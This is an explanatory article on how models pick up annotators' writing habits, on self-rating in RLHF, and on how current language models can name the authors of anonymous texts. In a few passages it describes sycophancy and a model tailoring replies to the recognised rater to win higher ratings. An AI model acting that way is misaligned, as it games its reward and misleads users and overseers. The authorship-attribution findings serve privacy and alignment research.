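# How models learn to recognise who wrote or rated a training example

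## Annotators, their traces in data, and training on human ratings

Developers of language models pay or invite people, called annotators, to write some of the training text, judge what a model has written, or do both. Annotators leave traces of their habits in this work, such as a favourite word or a typical sentence length, and a model trained on the data can learn these traces along with the task. The traces matter most when the person who judges a model's reply also wrote the request, because the request then contains clues to that person's preferences.

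### How a few people come to write a dataset

Many datasets for language understanding are crowdsourced. Researchers post a small paid task with instructions and a few worked examples, and workers complete it many times over. According to Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, researchers usually screen workers for quality and have the small group that remains produce examples in bulk. For one dataset, 99 workers wrote more than 100,000 examples. Geva and colleagues put the typical ratio at about one annotator for every 100 to 1,000 examples.

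Annotators' shares of the work vary widely around that average. Geva and colleagues had the worker identifiers for three datasets: MultiNLI, which contains sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, and OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which contain multiple-choice questions.

| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Share from the most productive annotator | Share from the top five |
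|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 9.6% | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17.1% | 70% |

Five people wrote roughly 70% of the CommonsenseQA questions, so a model trained on that dataset learns largely from their writing.

### Clues that give away the answer

Researchers found the best-known traces of annotators in 2018, in data for a task called natural language inference. The task is to label how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), researchers showed workers a photo caption as the premise and had them write one hypothesis for each label. Since the label describes a relation between the two sentences,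 someone who sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. The classifier treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, whose premises come from several genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues called the patterns behind these scores annotation artifacts. These patterns come from the way people produced the data, and they predict the label without being part of the task.

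In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model clearly beat guessing the most common label on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. The relative gains were largest on these two datasets, where workers wrote the hypotheses. In five other datasets, workers only labelled pairs that researchers had assembled by other means, and on three of those the model did no better than guessing the most common label. This suggests that clues enter more through the writing than the labelling. One dataset that researchers had converted automatically from an older resource doesn't fit this pattern. The model scored 87% on it, against 65% for guessing the most common label, in part because some hypotheses, such as a statement that some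 experts were sentient, are likely to be true whatever the premise. The model can exploit this kind of world knowledge even when annotators have done nothing wrong.

A single word can be enough of a clue. Poliak and colleagues measured how far a word gives away a label by the share of its occurrences that carry the label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

The word "sleeping" occurred 108 times, and the share of those occurrences labelled contradiction was 0.88. This is probably because photo captions mostly describe people and animals doing things, so a worker who needs a false sentence quickly can write that they are sleeping.

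Each of these examples is correct on its own, since a sleeping dog isn't running through a field. Gururangan and colleagues point out that artifacts skew the sample without making individual examples incorrect, which also makes the artifacts hard to remove. If a researcher deletes every contradiction that contains the word "no", "no" becomes a sign of the other two labels. Models given both sentences do far better on examples that contain the clues. The best of the three strong systems that Gururangan and colleagues retested scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that their hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on those it had got wrong.

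Developers now often use language models instead of people to write such data, and on this task the switch made the clues stronger. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 86% to 96% on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on the human ones.

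### Shared habits and personal habits

Some artifacts appear in the work of everyone who did the task, because they come from the task itself. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for the most common word pattern in the worked examples given in the instructions for each of 14 datasets. On average, that pattern appeared in about 73% of a dataset's worked examples and about 61% of what the workers then wrote. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, 36% of the worked examples asked for the name of a person or thing, as did nearly 60% of the collected questions. When Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two datasets using instructions without examples, the pattern became much rarer, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect what questions of that kind look like.

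SNLI very probably has artifacts of this sort. Its guidelines used "animals outdoors" as an example of something entailed by a description of two dogs in a field, and Gururangan and colleagues found "animal" and "outdoors" among the words most typical of entailment. Such clues can also be impersonal. Proebsting and Poliak trained a classifier only on human hypotheses, and it scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on the human test set. A habit that hundreds of workers share with a machine can help a classifier predict the label, but not which worker wrote the hypothesis.

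Other artifacts are peculiar to a person. Suppose one worker writes contradictions by saying that the people are asleep, and another by changing the dog to a cat. A model trained on thousands of sentences from each could learn both habits, and could also learn to tell the two workers apart. Geva and colleagues found evidence of personal artifacts in real data, including a classifier that could identify the most productive annotators from the text of their examples. Only personal artifacts can help a model work out who is making a request. If new workers are given the same instructions, the shared artifacts will reappear in their data, but the previous workers' personal ones will not.

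### From a comparison to a trained model

Chat assistants learn in part from a different sort of annotation, in which a person states a preference between two replies. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Lambert (2026) describes the standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can already follow requests to some extent. Someone writes a prompt, and either the model produces two replies or two different models produce one each. A person then chooses the better reply. The prompt, the two replies and the choice make up one comparison. Developers collect many comparisons, then use them in a fourth step that involves two models.

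One is the reward model, which learns to predict the choices. It takes in a prompt x together with a reply y and gives out a single number, the score r(x, y). The chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired contests. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a reply's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to score the replies people chose higher than the ones they rejected. Raters may record how strongly they prefer a reply, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

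The reward model takes the prompt as part of its input, so it can use any mark the prompt's author left there. But the formula predicts the choice from only the gap between the two replies' scores, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. A mark of authorship therefore affects the prediction only if it changes which kind of reply wins, as it would if the shorter answer tended to win on prompts in one person's style.

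The other model is the policy, which writes the replies and is the model that users eventually interact with. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. At this stage, a single reward model takes the place of all the raters. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

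Training on human comparisons is now one of several stages. Lambert describes developers who also train models on problems with checkable answers and collect many preferences from AI models. The mix of human and AI preferences used to train the newest systems is not public, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Training on human ratings involves an author, who writes the prompt, and a rater, who chooses between the replies. These can be different people, but in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, one crowdworker did both, which is self-rating. At each of the model's turns in a conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. Anthropic's researchers selected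 workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their side of the dialogue was, on the conjecture that people who write well also judge well. This selection favours workers whose writing has a good deal of style for a model to recognise.

Inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote the prompt should also label the replies. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with their stated beliefs at the expense of the truth.

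### Recognising, naming and adapting

Discussions of this worry tend to run together three abilities that a model may have separately.

Recognising a repeat contributor means telling which member of a known group produced an example. A model can do this without a name if the prompt resembles a few hundred others by the same person. Language models are good at choosing from a short list. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that they picked the right author of a scientific text from a handful of candidates 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers.

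Naming a writer means identifying who wrote a text without a list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could name the writers of 55% of 15,000 unpublished reviews from a machine learning conference. Its accuracy depended on how much of a writer's text was probably in its original training data, so an annotator who has never published anything is hard to name. But the same annotator may have written a thousand prompts for one training set, which is plenty for a model to learn to recognise their writing.

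Adapting means giving a different reply because of who the person is, and it doesn't follow from either of the others. A model that could identify every annotator might still answer them all alike. A model can also adjust to a prompt without using its author's identity. If someone states a political opinion and the model agrees, it may be responding only to the opinion, and would agree with any stranger who typed the same words. To show that a model adapts to a person, an experimenter has to keep the substance of the request fixed and vary only the signs of who wrote it.

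In self-rating, the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies. The prompt carries traces of its author, so if annotators differ in what they like, a model gets higher ratings by recognising the author and fitting its reply to that person's preferences. This path from prompt to author to rating is the identity channel. The obvious way to block it is reassignment, which gives each comparison to a rater drawn at random, independently of who wrote the prompt. Can a model tell from a self-rated prompt who will rate its reply, and does reassignment prevent this?

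## Experiments in which a classifier recognised the annotator

Evidence that a model can tell annotators apart goes back to experiments by Geva and colleagues on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI. They took BERT-base, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on each dataset. In separate experiments, they gave the model the annotator's identity, had it predict the annotator from the text, and tested it on annotators whose examples were not in its training data.

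### Giving the model the annotator's identity

Geva and colleagues first put a code for the annotator in front of every example. An example with text x and correct answer y became ((z, x), y), where z is the code, and BERT still predicted y. Most annotators had examples in both the training and test sets, so the model could learn what answers to expect with each code.

| Dataset | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code | p-value |
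|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.018 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 0.12 |
| MultiNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | 0.0000005 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the code made no difference at all. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The gain on CommonsenseQA does not meet that threshold and may be luck. The evidence is strongest for MultiNLI, although its gain is the smallest, because its test portion has nearly 10,000 sentence pairs. OpenBookQA's test portion has 500 questions, so its gain of 4.2 points amounts to 21 questions.

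The code must have helped by changing how the model interpreted the text, because it couldn't have given away the answers by itself. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected MultiNLI in much the same way as SNLI, with one hypothesis per label, so every worker produced the labels in roughly equal numbers. OpenBookQA's workers put the correct answer first in 69% of the questions they submitted, but Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, shuffled the options before they released the data. The code might have helped if, for example, the word "only" tended to mark a neutral sentence in one worker's writing and a contradiction in another's.

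In other data, the author's identity is nearly the same as the label. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) describes a set of about 16,000 tweets in which all 1,939 racist tweets came from 5 of the 1,875 authors. A model could do well on that category just by learning to recognise those five authors.

### Predicting the annotator from the text

A model in ordinary training gets no such code. To test whether a model could identify the annotator from the text alone, Geva and colleagues trained BERT to predict who had written each example. There were six possible labels, one for each of the five annotators who had written the most examples in the dataset and "other" for everyone else.

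The classifier received a separate F1 score for each annotator. F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the examples attributed to an annotator that the annotator wrote. Recall is the share of the annotator's examples that the classifier attributed to them.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.64, and only a classifier that makes no mistakes about the annotator scores 1. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on the top five annotators of CommonsenseQA and 0.8 on the top annotator of OpenBookQA. It scored below 0.5 on each of the top five annotators of MultiNLI.

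A baseline for these scores is a classifier that attributes every example to the same person. Its recall for that person would be 1, and its precision would be that person's share of the data. For the most productive annotator, this gives an F1 of about 0.39 on OpenBookQA, 0.29 on CommonsenseQA and 0.18 on MultiNLI. BERT did far better on the two question datasets. Geva and colleagues write that it "struggles" on MultiNLI, but even a score of 0.4 there would be more than twice the baseline.

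"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" also reports that the classifier recognised annotators better the more examples they had written. The number of examples alone can't explain this, because the classifier recognised annotators better in CommonsenseQA, where the top annotator wrote only about 1,900 questions, than in MultiNLI, where the top annotator worked on about 38,600 sentence pairs. The annotator's share of the dataset fits the results better. The top five annotators wrote most of CommonsenseQA, so the classifier had few others to confuse them with. In MultiNLI, the 375 annotators outside the top five produced 78% of the data. A MultiNLI example also contains less of the annotator's own writing. The premise, which averages 22 words, comes from existing sources such as government reports and travel guides, and the annotator writes only the hypothesis, which is usually shorter.

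### Testing on people the model had not seen

If a model relies on annotators' habits, it should do worse on examples from annotators it wasn't trained on. Geva and colleagues re-split each dataset so that no annotator contributed to both the training and test sets (an annotator-disjoint split). They held out each of the top five annotators in turn, and separately held out five groups of five annotators who had each written little. They compared each result with accuracy on a random split of the same size.

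| Dataset | Change for single top annotators (points) | Change for groups of minor annotators (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −13.5 to +8.2 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MultiNLI | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The only consistent result is on OpenBookQA, where accuracy fell for all five groups of minor annotators, by up to 23 points. Those groups were small, with 44 to 131 questions each. On CommonsenseQA, Geva and colleagues report drops of up to 10 points, but in four of the five groups the standard deviation across repeated runs was larger than the change, so these results are weak evidence.

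Testing a model on examples from held-out annotators detects only its reliance on personal habits. Parmar and colleagues found that models also struggle to generalise beyond the patterns that workers copy from the instructions, a weakness this test doesn't expose.

### Unfamiliar writers and difficult ones

Accuracy can also change because the new person writes harder or easier questions, which probably explains why the results for single annotators go both ways. Geva and colleagues therefore added a step to separate the difficulty of the questions from the model's unfamiliarity with the annotator. They took one of the top annotators, whose examples were all in the test set, and moved a random 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training set, removing the same number of other examples to keep its size constant. Seeing a few of the person's examples should help a lot with the rest if the model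 doesn't know the person's habits, but not much if the questions are simply hard.

Accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all of the top five annotators on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed on MultiNLI. Geva and colleagues attribute this to MultiNLI's size and its more even distribution of work among annotators. Hundreds of thousands of training sentences by more than 370 people probably already contain most of one more person's writing habits, so adding that person's sentences helps little.

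This is the most informative of their experiments because BERT got no codes and wasn't told to identify anyone. It learned something specific to each person while training only on the ordinary task. However, it may have learned how a person's questions tend to work without representing that they share an author. The six-label classifier shows that the text contains enough information to identify the author, and the moved examples show that familiarity with a person's work improves performance. Neither result shows that a model trained only on the task sorts examples by author.

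Geva and colleagues moved examples only for the top annotators. The largest drops, including the one of 23 points, were for groups of minor annotators, which had no such check. People who wrote only a few questions may have written worse ones, which could also explain these drops.

### The same test on other datasets

Soon afterwards, two groups ran versions of the test on unseen annotators and published conflicting conclusions. In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used TVQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about clips from television shows. They gave RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, the questions and answer options without the clips. It got 49% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They then took the ten most productive annotators and held out each in turn, training the model on the other nine and testing it on the tenth. Compared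 with a model trained on all ten, accuracy was lower for nine of the held-out annotators, by up to 20.6 percentage points, and 23.2 points higher for the other one.

These comparisons are between one person's questions and an average over ten people, so they again do not separate familiarity from difficulty. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model on each annotator's own questions, and they report its accuracy in the text for four annotators. It is fairer to compare those figures with the accuracy for the same person when held out.

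| Annotator | Trained on the annotator's own questions | Trained on the other nine annotators |
|---|---|---|
| w118 | 90.0% | 73.8% |
| w14 | 64.5% | 48.9% |
| w24 | 31.4% | 30.5% |
| w313 | 24.6% | 30.0% |

For w118 and w14, a model that had learned from the annotator scored about 16 points higher than the other model, even though the other model had learned from nine people. It had no advantage for w24 and w313, so their drops in the published comparison, which were the largest, reflect hard questions. The annotator whose accuracy went up, w118, is one of the clearest cases of a personal habit. Annotators evidently vary in how strong a trace they leave in their questions, and some leave almost none that helps with the answer.

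Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) reported counter-evidence in *Adversarial NLI*. They had workers write hypotheses that would fool a model, in three rounds, each with a stronger model. Because of the findings of Geva and colleagues, they reserved some workers for the test set. They called the difference between the models' accuracy on these workers' examples and on the whole test set negligible, and concluded that the models did not rely too much on annotators' writing styles.

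| Training data from Adversarial NLI | BERT, whole test set | BERT, reserved workers | RoBERTa, whole test set | RoBERTa, reserved workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 19.9% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Round 1 | 35.0% | 34.2% | 35.8% | 36.8% |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 44.6% | 43.2% | 43.7% | 41.4% |
| All three rounds | 50.5% | 46.3% | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Before training on the other workers' examples, the models did no worse on the reserved workers' sentences than on the rest. After all three rounds, both models did about 4 points worse on them. Training on the dataset raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 21 points on the whole test set but by only 16 points on the reserved workers, which would fit with part of the improvement coming from learning the habits of particular workers. The whole test set includes the reserved workers, so this comparison understates the gap. The reserved workers might have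 contributed more to the hardest round, which would produce a similar pattern. Still, "negligible" seems the wrong word for a 4-point gap, which is larger than the gain Geva and colleagues got on MultiNLI by supplying the annotator's code.

Both groups repeated the test on unseen annotators. The closest recent counterpart to the experiment in which BERT guessed the author is from privacy research and studies chatbot users instead of annotators.

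### Style or topic

A classifier that identifies an author may have learned how the person writes or only what they write about, a long-standing concern among authorship researchers. *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (2025) explains that if each person keeps to their own subjects, telling people apart becomes too easy and the scores come out too high. Newer neural methods can also tie an author's identity to topic instead of style, according to *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026).

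With CommonsenseQA, a serious worry is that a classifier may recognise annotators by their topics rather than their style. In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) gave each worker a concept, such as "river", and three related ones, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker wrote three questions about rivers, one with each related concept as its answer, and every question listed all three among its options. The dataset has 12,247 questions on 2,254 concepts, or between five and six per concept, so a typical concept belongs to only a couple of workers. If a random split puts one question about rivers in the training set and another in the test set, a classifier can identify the worker from the word "river" and the options.

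The same arrangement could have inflated the gains from moving examples into training. When 30% of a person's questions move, about half of the remaining ones have at least one companion on the same concept among those moved. The model can then learn which option was right in the companion and rule it out. But OpenBookQA has no such trios. Mihaylov and colleagues showed the worker a random science fact, such as "metal is a thermal conductor", for each question. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by a similar amount, so shared concepts can't be the whole explanation.

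OpenBookQA is therefore better evidence for personal style, with an F1 of 0.8 for an annotator who didn't choose the underlying facts. The worker did choose how to illustrate them, though, and a habit such as using kitchen utensils in every question about heat is part style and part topic. Recognition was weakest in MultiNLI, where no premise occurs in both the training and the test portions, so the classifier couldn't match examples by their premises. The order of the datasets suggests that topic may have helped the classifier, but the annotators' shares of the data explain the order equally well. A test that kept all CommonsenseQA questions about one concept on the same side of the split would show how well the classifier recognises annotators when it can't rely on shared concepts.

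Unlike the text in all three datasets, chatbot prompts are usually about a subject the writer chose. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who holds a user's old conversations can recognise the same user in new, anonymous ones. They converted only the user's side of each conversation into a list of numbers, using one of Google's embedding models, which gives texts of similar meaning similar lists. In the simplest version of the attack, they attributed each new conversation to the user with the most similar old one, unless even that was too different.

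In SWE-Chat, a collection of requests to coding assistants, the method correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the returning users. In WildChat, a much larger collection of general conversations, the figure was about 10%. The threshold was set so that at most 10% of users who weren't in the old data got a false match. Random guessing linked no more than 5% of the SWE-Chat users and 1% of the WildChat users.

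Pham and colleagues then tried to disguise the users. One tool rewrote all prompts in a formal register, and another replaced names with placeholders and removed emoji, odd capitals and catchphrases. Neither made much difference, which suggests that the attack relied mainly on content. A programmer who works on the same project for months, for example, keeps asking about the same things. But the measure is lenient. A single correct link is enough to count a user as recognised, so a disguise would have to work on every conversation to show up in the results. On WildChat, a method that only counts sequences of four characters also did about as well as the embeddings, so spelling and punctuation may have played some part.

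In chat data too, classifiers can use more than topic. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a simple classifier to tell which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. For three of the collections, they chose conversations with the same mix of topics, purposes, follow-ups and lengths, and accuracy in telling any two apart fell by only 3 to 6 points. Their topic categories are broad, so finer differences in subject matter may remain.

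The classifier did best on the Anthropic collection in which crowdworkers rated the replies to their own prompts, recognising it 86% of the time. The traces it detected come from a whole group and its instructions, and don't single out any one worker. But the classifier worked from the internal representations of a language model that Suh and Chang had left unchanged, so such a model already encodes much of what separates paid annotators' prompts from ordinary users', without being trained to distinguish them.

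Attempts to isolate style have only partly succeeded. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) describes models of individual authors, each built from 50 documents, and says that these models may still partly capture topic. Desai and colleagues found that current language models name authors more often from a full text than from its topic alone, so the language models don't depend only on knowing who works on what.

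The kind of clue makes little difference to the identity channel. If an annotator writes mostly about gardening and also rates the replies, the subject identifies the rater just as well as a favourite phrase would. The kind of clue does matter for defences, because a developer can have a model rewrite prompts in a neutral style but can't remove the subject of a question and still get a useful answer.

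### Annotators who wrote little

Geva and colleagues report F1 scores for at most five people per dataset. They grouped everyone else as "other", so the experiment provides no evidence that a model can recognise the remaining 79 annotators of OpenBookQA or 375 of MultiNLI. The drops for minor annotators on OpenBookQA suggest that people who wrote perhaps 10 to 25 questions each differ from the rest, unless their questions were just harder. Even if they do differ, that doesn't show that a model could recognise each of them individually.

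Among chatbot users, Pham and colleagues recognised a much larger share in SWE-Chat, which has an average of 27 conversations per user, than in WildChat, which has 7. This gives only a rough idea of how recognition depends on the amount of data per user, because the two collections also differ in other ways. SWE-Chat has only 146 users, about 30 of whom were among the returning users in the main test, while WildChat has more than 25,000, and it is easier to identify someone among fewer candidates. Giving the attacker more old conversations didn't necessarily improve recognition, because the extra data also brought in more candidates. Recognition became worse as the old conversations became more out of date.

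Paid annotators are closer to the easy end of this range. A project may have a few dozen or a few hundred of them, and many write hundreds of prompts within weeks or months. These methods would probably fail to recognise an annotator who contributes ten prompts to a project with thousands of workers.

### People who only rate

In every dataset that Geva and colleagues used, the annotators wrote text, and the classifier recognised them from that text. Someone who only rates adds nothing to the model's input. If two raters judge the same pair of replies to a prompt that neither of them wrote, the prompt and replies are identical in both cases, so no classifier could tell from them which rater made the choice.

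A rater's choices reflect their habits, but a model can use those habits only if it knows which choices came from the same person. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that supplying this information as a plain-text identifier lowered accuracy, while supplying it as a learned representation of each rater often raised it. The text of an example also helps identify its rater if raters aren't assigned at random, for instance if one person handles all the prompts about law or all those in Finnish.

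When people rate replies to their own prompts, the input again includes text the rater wrote, and the conditions favour recognition more than they did in 2019. Workers on the older datasets started from an assigned fact, concept or premise, whereas someone chatting with a model can often choose both the subject and the words. But the earlier gains from knowing the annotator came from habits in how people wrote questions and answers. The identity channel also requires annotators to differ in which replies they prefer, and those gains are not evidence that they do.

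## What current language models can tell about a writer from one text

BERT could recognise an annotator only after training on many of that person's examples. The strongest current language models can sometimes name a writer from a single text, without other samples to compare it with. Whether they could identify an annotator this way depends on which habits identify a writer and where a model learned them.

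### What gives a writer away

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to work out who wrote a text. It relies on the observation that authors "tend to write in relatively consistent" ways (Programming Historian tutorial, 2018). The most useful habits are often ones that writers don't notice, such as how often they use function words like "the", "of" and "but". These words do grammatical work and appear in texts on any subject. Alexander Hamilton wrote "upon" far more often than James Madison did, which helped statisticians in the 1960s decide who had written the disputed Federalist Papers.

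Punctuation, spelling and sentence length can be just as personal. Many classifiers capture some of these habits by counting character n-grams, which are short runs of characters, including spaces and punctuation marks. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which runs of two or three characters were among the most accurate features. Runs of characters were also more reliable than common words when the texts differed in topic or genre. Longer runs reflect more of a text's subject matter.

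Writers also return to the same subjects and describe themselves. In one example from Desai and colleagues, the writer of a signed review for a scientific journal mentioned being "primarily a wellbeing researcher". Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person and listed that phrase among its deciding reasons, along with the British spelling and a specialist's view of a debate about income and happiness, though each clue alone would fit many people.

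*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) compared some of these features by training a separate copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on each of eight authors' works. When the researchers kept only the function words, or only the other words, the models still learned patterns specific to each author, though less well than from the full text. Models trained only on the sequence of parts of speech struggled to tell the authors apart. Word choice therefore seems to help identify a writer more than grammatical patterns do.

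### How a simple classifier reaches a guess

Burrows' Delta, which John Burrows published in 2002, is one of the simplest methods and still in use. Desai and colleagues used a version of it, with the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting, to compare the styles of AI models. The method first works out how often each feature occurs in a text. It then converts each rate into a z-score, which measures how unusual the rate is within the whole collection:

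z = (rate in this text − average rate) / standard deviation

The distance between an unknown text and a candidate's known writing is the average gap between their z-scores:

Delta = average over all features of |z(unknown) − z(candidate)|

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the guess. Suppose there are two annotators, A and B, and three features. These invented rates are per 1,000 words:

| Feature | Average | Standard deviation | Annotator A | Annotator B | Unknown text |
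|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 50 | 10 | 60 | 45 | 57 |
| "just" | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Commas | 45 | 15 | 60 | 30 | 51 |

The z-scores are 0.7, −0.5 and 0.4 for the unknown text, 1.0, −1.0 and 1.0 for A, and −0.5, 1.5 and −1.0 for B. The gaps between the unknown text and A are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, so Delta is about 0.47. For B the gaps are 1.2, 2.0 and 1.4, so Delta is about 1.53. A has the smaller Delta, so the method attributes the unknown text to A. Without the z-scores, commas and "the" would outweigh "just", because the rates of commas and "the" vary over a wider range.

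Delta works well on books and badly on short prompts. In WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations that Pham and colleagues used, the median conversation contains only 45 words from the user. A single "just" in 45 words is a rate of 22 per 1,000, which in this example gives a z-score of 9, so one chance word would outweigh everything else. Delta also picks the nearest candidate even when the real author isn't on the list, and more candidates mean more chances of a false match. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) lists difficulty with large numbers of candidates as a common weakness of attribution methods.

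### Naming a writer with no candidates

Desai and colleagues gave each language model one text, with no list of candidates, and told it to name the author as precisely as it could, list its evidence and state its confidence. The models had no web access, tools or other samples of the person's writing.

The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 reviewers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public, so the models can't have memorised who wrote them. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had access to the reviews as a programme co-chair of the conference and ran this part of the study alone. Another test used unpublished reviews that six people contributed. The remaining texts were public but went online after 22 September 2026, later than the models' training data.

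| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% |
| Other unpublished reviews | 398 | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| Research papers | 120 | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Stories | 206 | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| Published reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% |

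The scoring was strict for most of these texts. For Reddit text, the model had to give the exact username. For the ICML reviews, Desai and colleagues accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, but Fable 5.2 would still have scored 50% without that allowance. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. The figures for published reviews are low partly because of machine-written text, which a detector found in about half of them.

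Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 14% of stories with fewer than 500 words and 43% of those with more than 4,000, although there were only about 30 stories in each group. The Reddit comments all had at least 200 words, several times the length of a typical WildChat conversation, so these results probably overstate what a model could do with an ordinary prompt.

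The overall accuracy also doesn't show that the model identifies some writers almost every time. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 reported an average confidence of 17% and was right 27% of the time. It reported a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or more. Confidence was much less reliable for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reported an average of 43% and was right 5% of the time.

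### How much the topic explains

A model might name a paper's authors just by knowing who works on the subject. To test this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that a detector had classified as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 part of the information about each paper and asked it to name two researchers, one senior and one early in their career. An answer counted as correct if either person was an author.

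| What Opus 5.5 received | Question | Papers with an author named |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

Keywords led to an author for only four papers, so broad knowledge of a field isn't enough. A precise description of the research was much more useful. The full text added another eight papers, but that gain isn't a measure of style. The researchers had removed the authors' names and the bibliography but kept citations in the body, which can point to the authors' own earlier work. The full text also contains details of method and argument, and the researchers asked a different question about it. The test therefore shows that the models use more than the general topic, but not how much of the rest is style.

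The contrast is sharper for reviews, because many people could review the same paper. Opus 5.5 correctly identified the reviewer 2% of the time from the paper's title and abstract, and 28% of the time from the review itself. Some of this difference, too, comes from content. Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work, but still identified 17% of those who didn't.

The models' explanations suggest that content matters a great deal. In the ICML test, Fable 5.2 was more often right when it cited technical reasoning or references to earlier research, and more often wrong when it cited the review's form and layout. But a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and it may cite layout only when it has no better evidence.

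### Writers whom the model hasn't read

The people whom the models named had usually written a lot in public. Desai and colleagues counted each Reddit user's posts and comments in the same forum over the year to May 2026:

| Posts and comments in the year | Texts tested | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
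| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Stories followed the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the writer for all 34 stories whose author had over 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, but for only 3 of the 71 whose author had no profile there.

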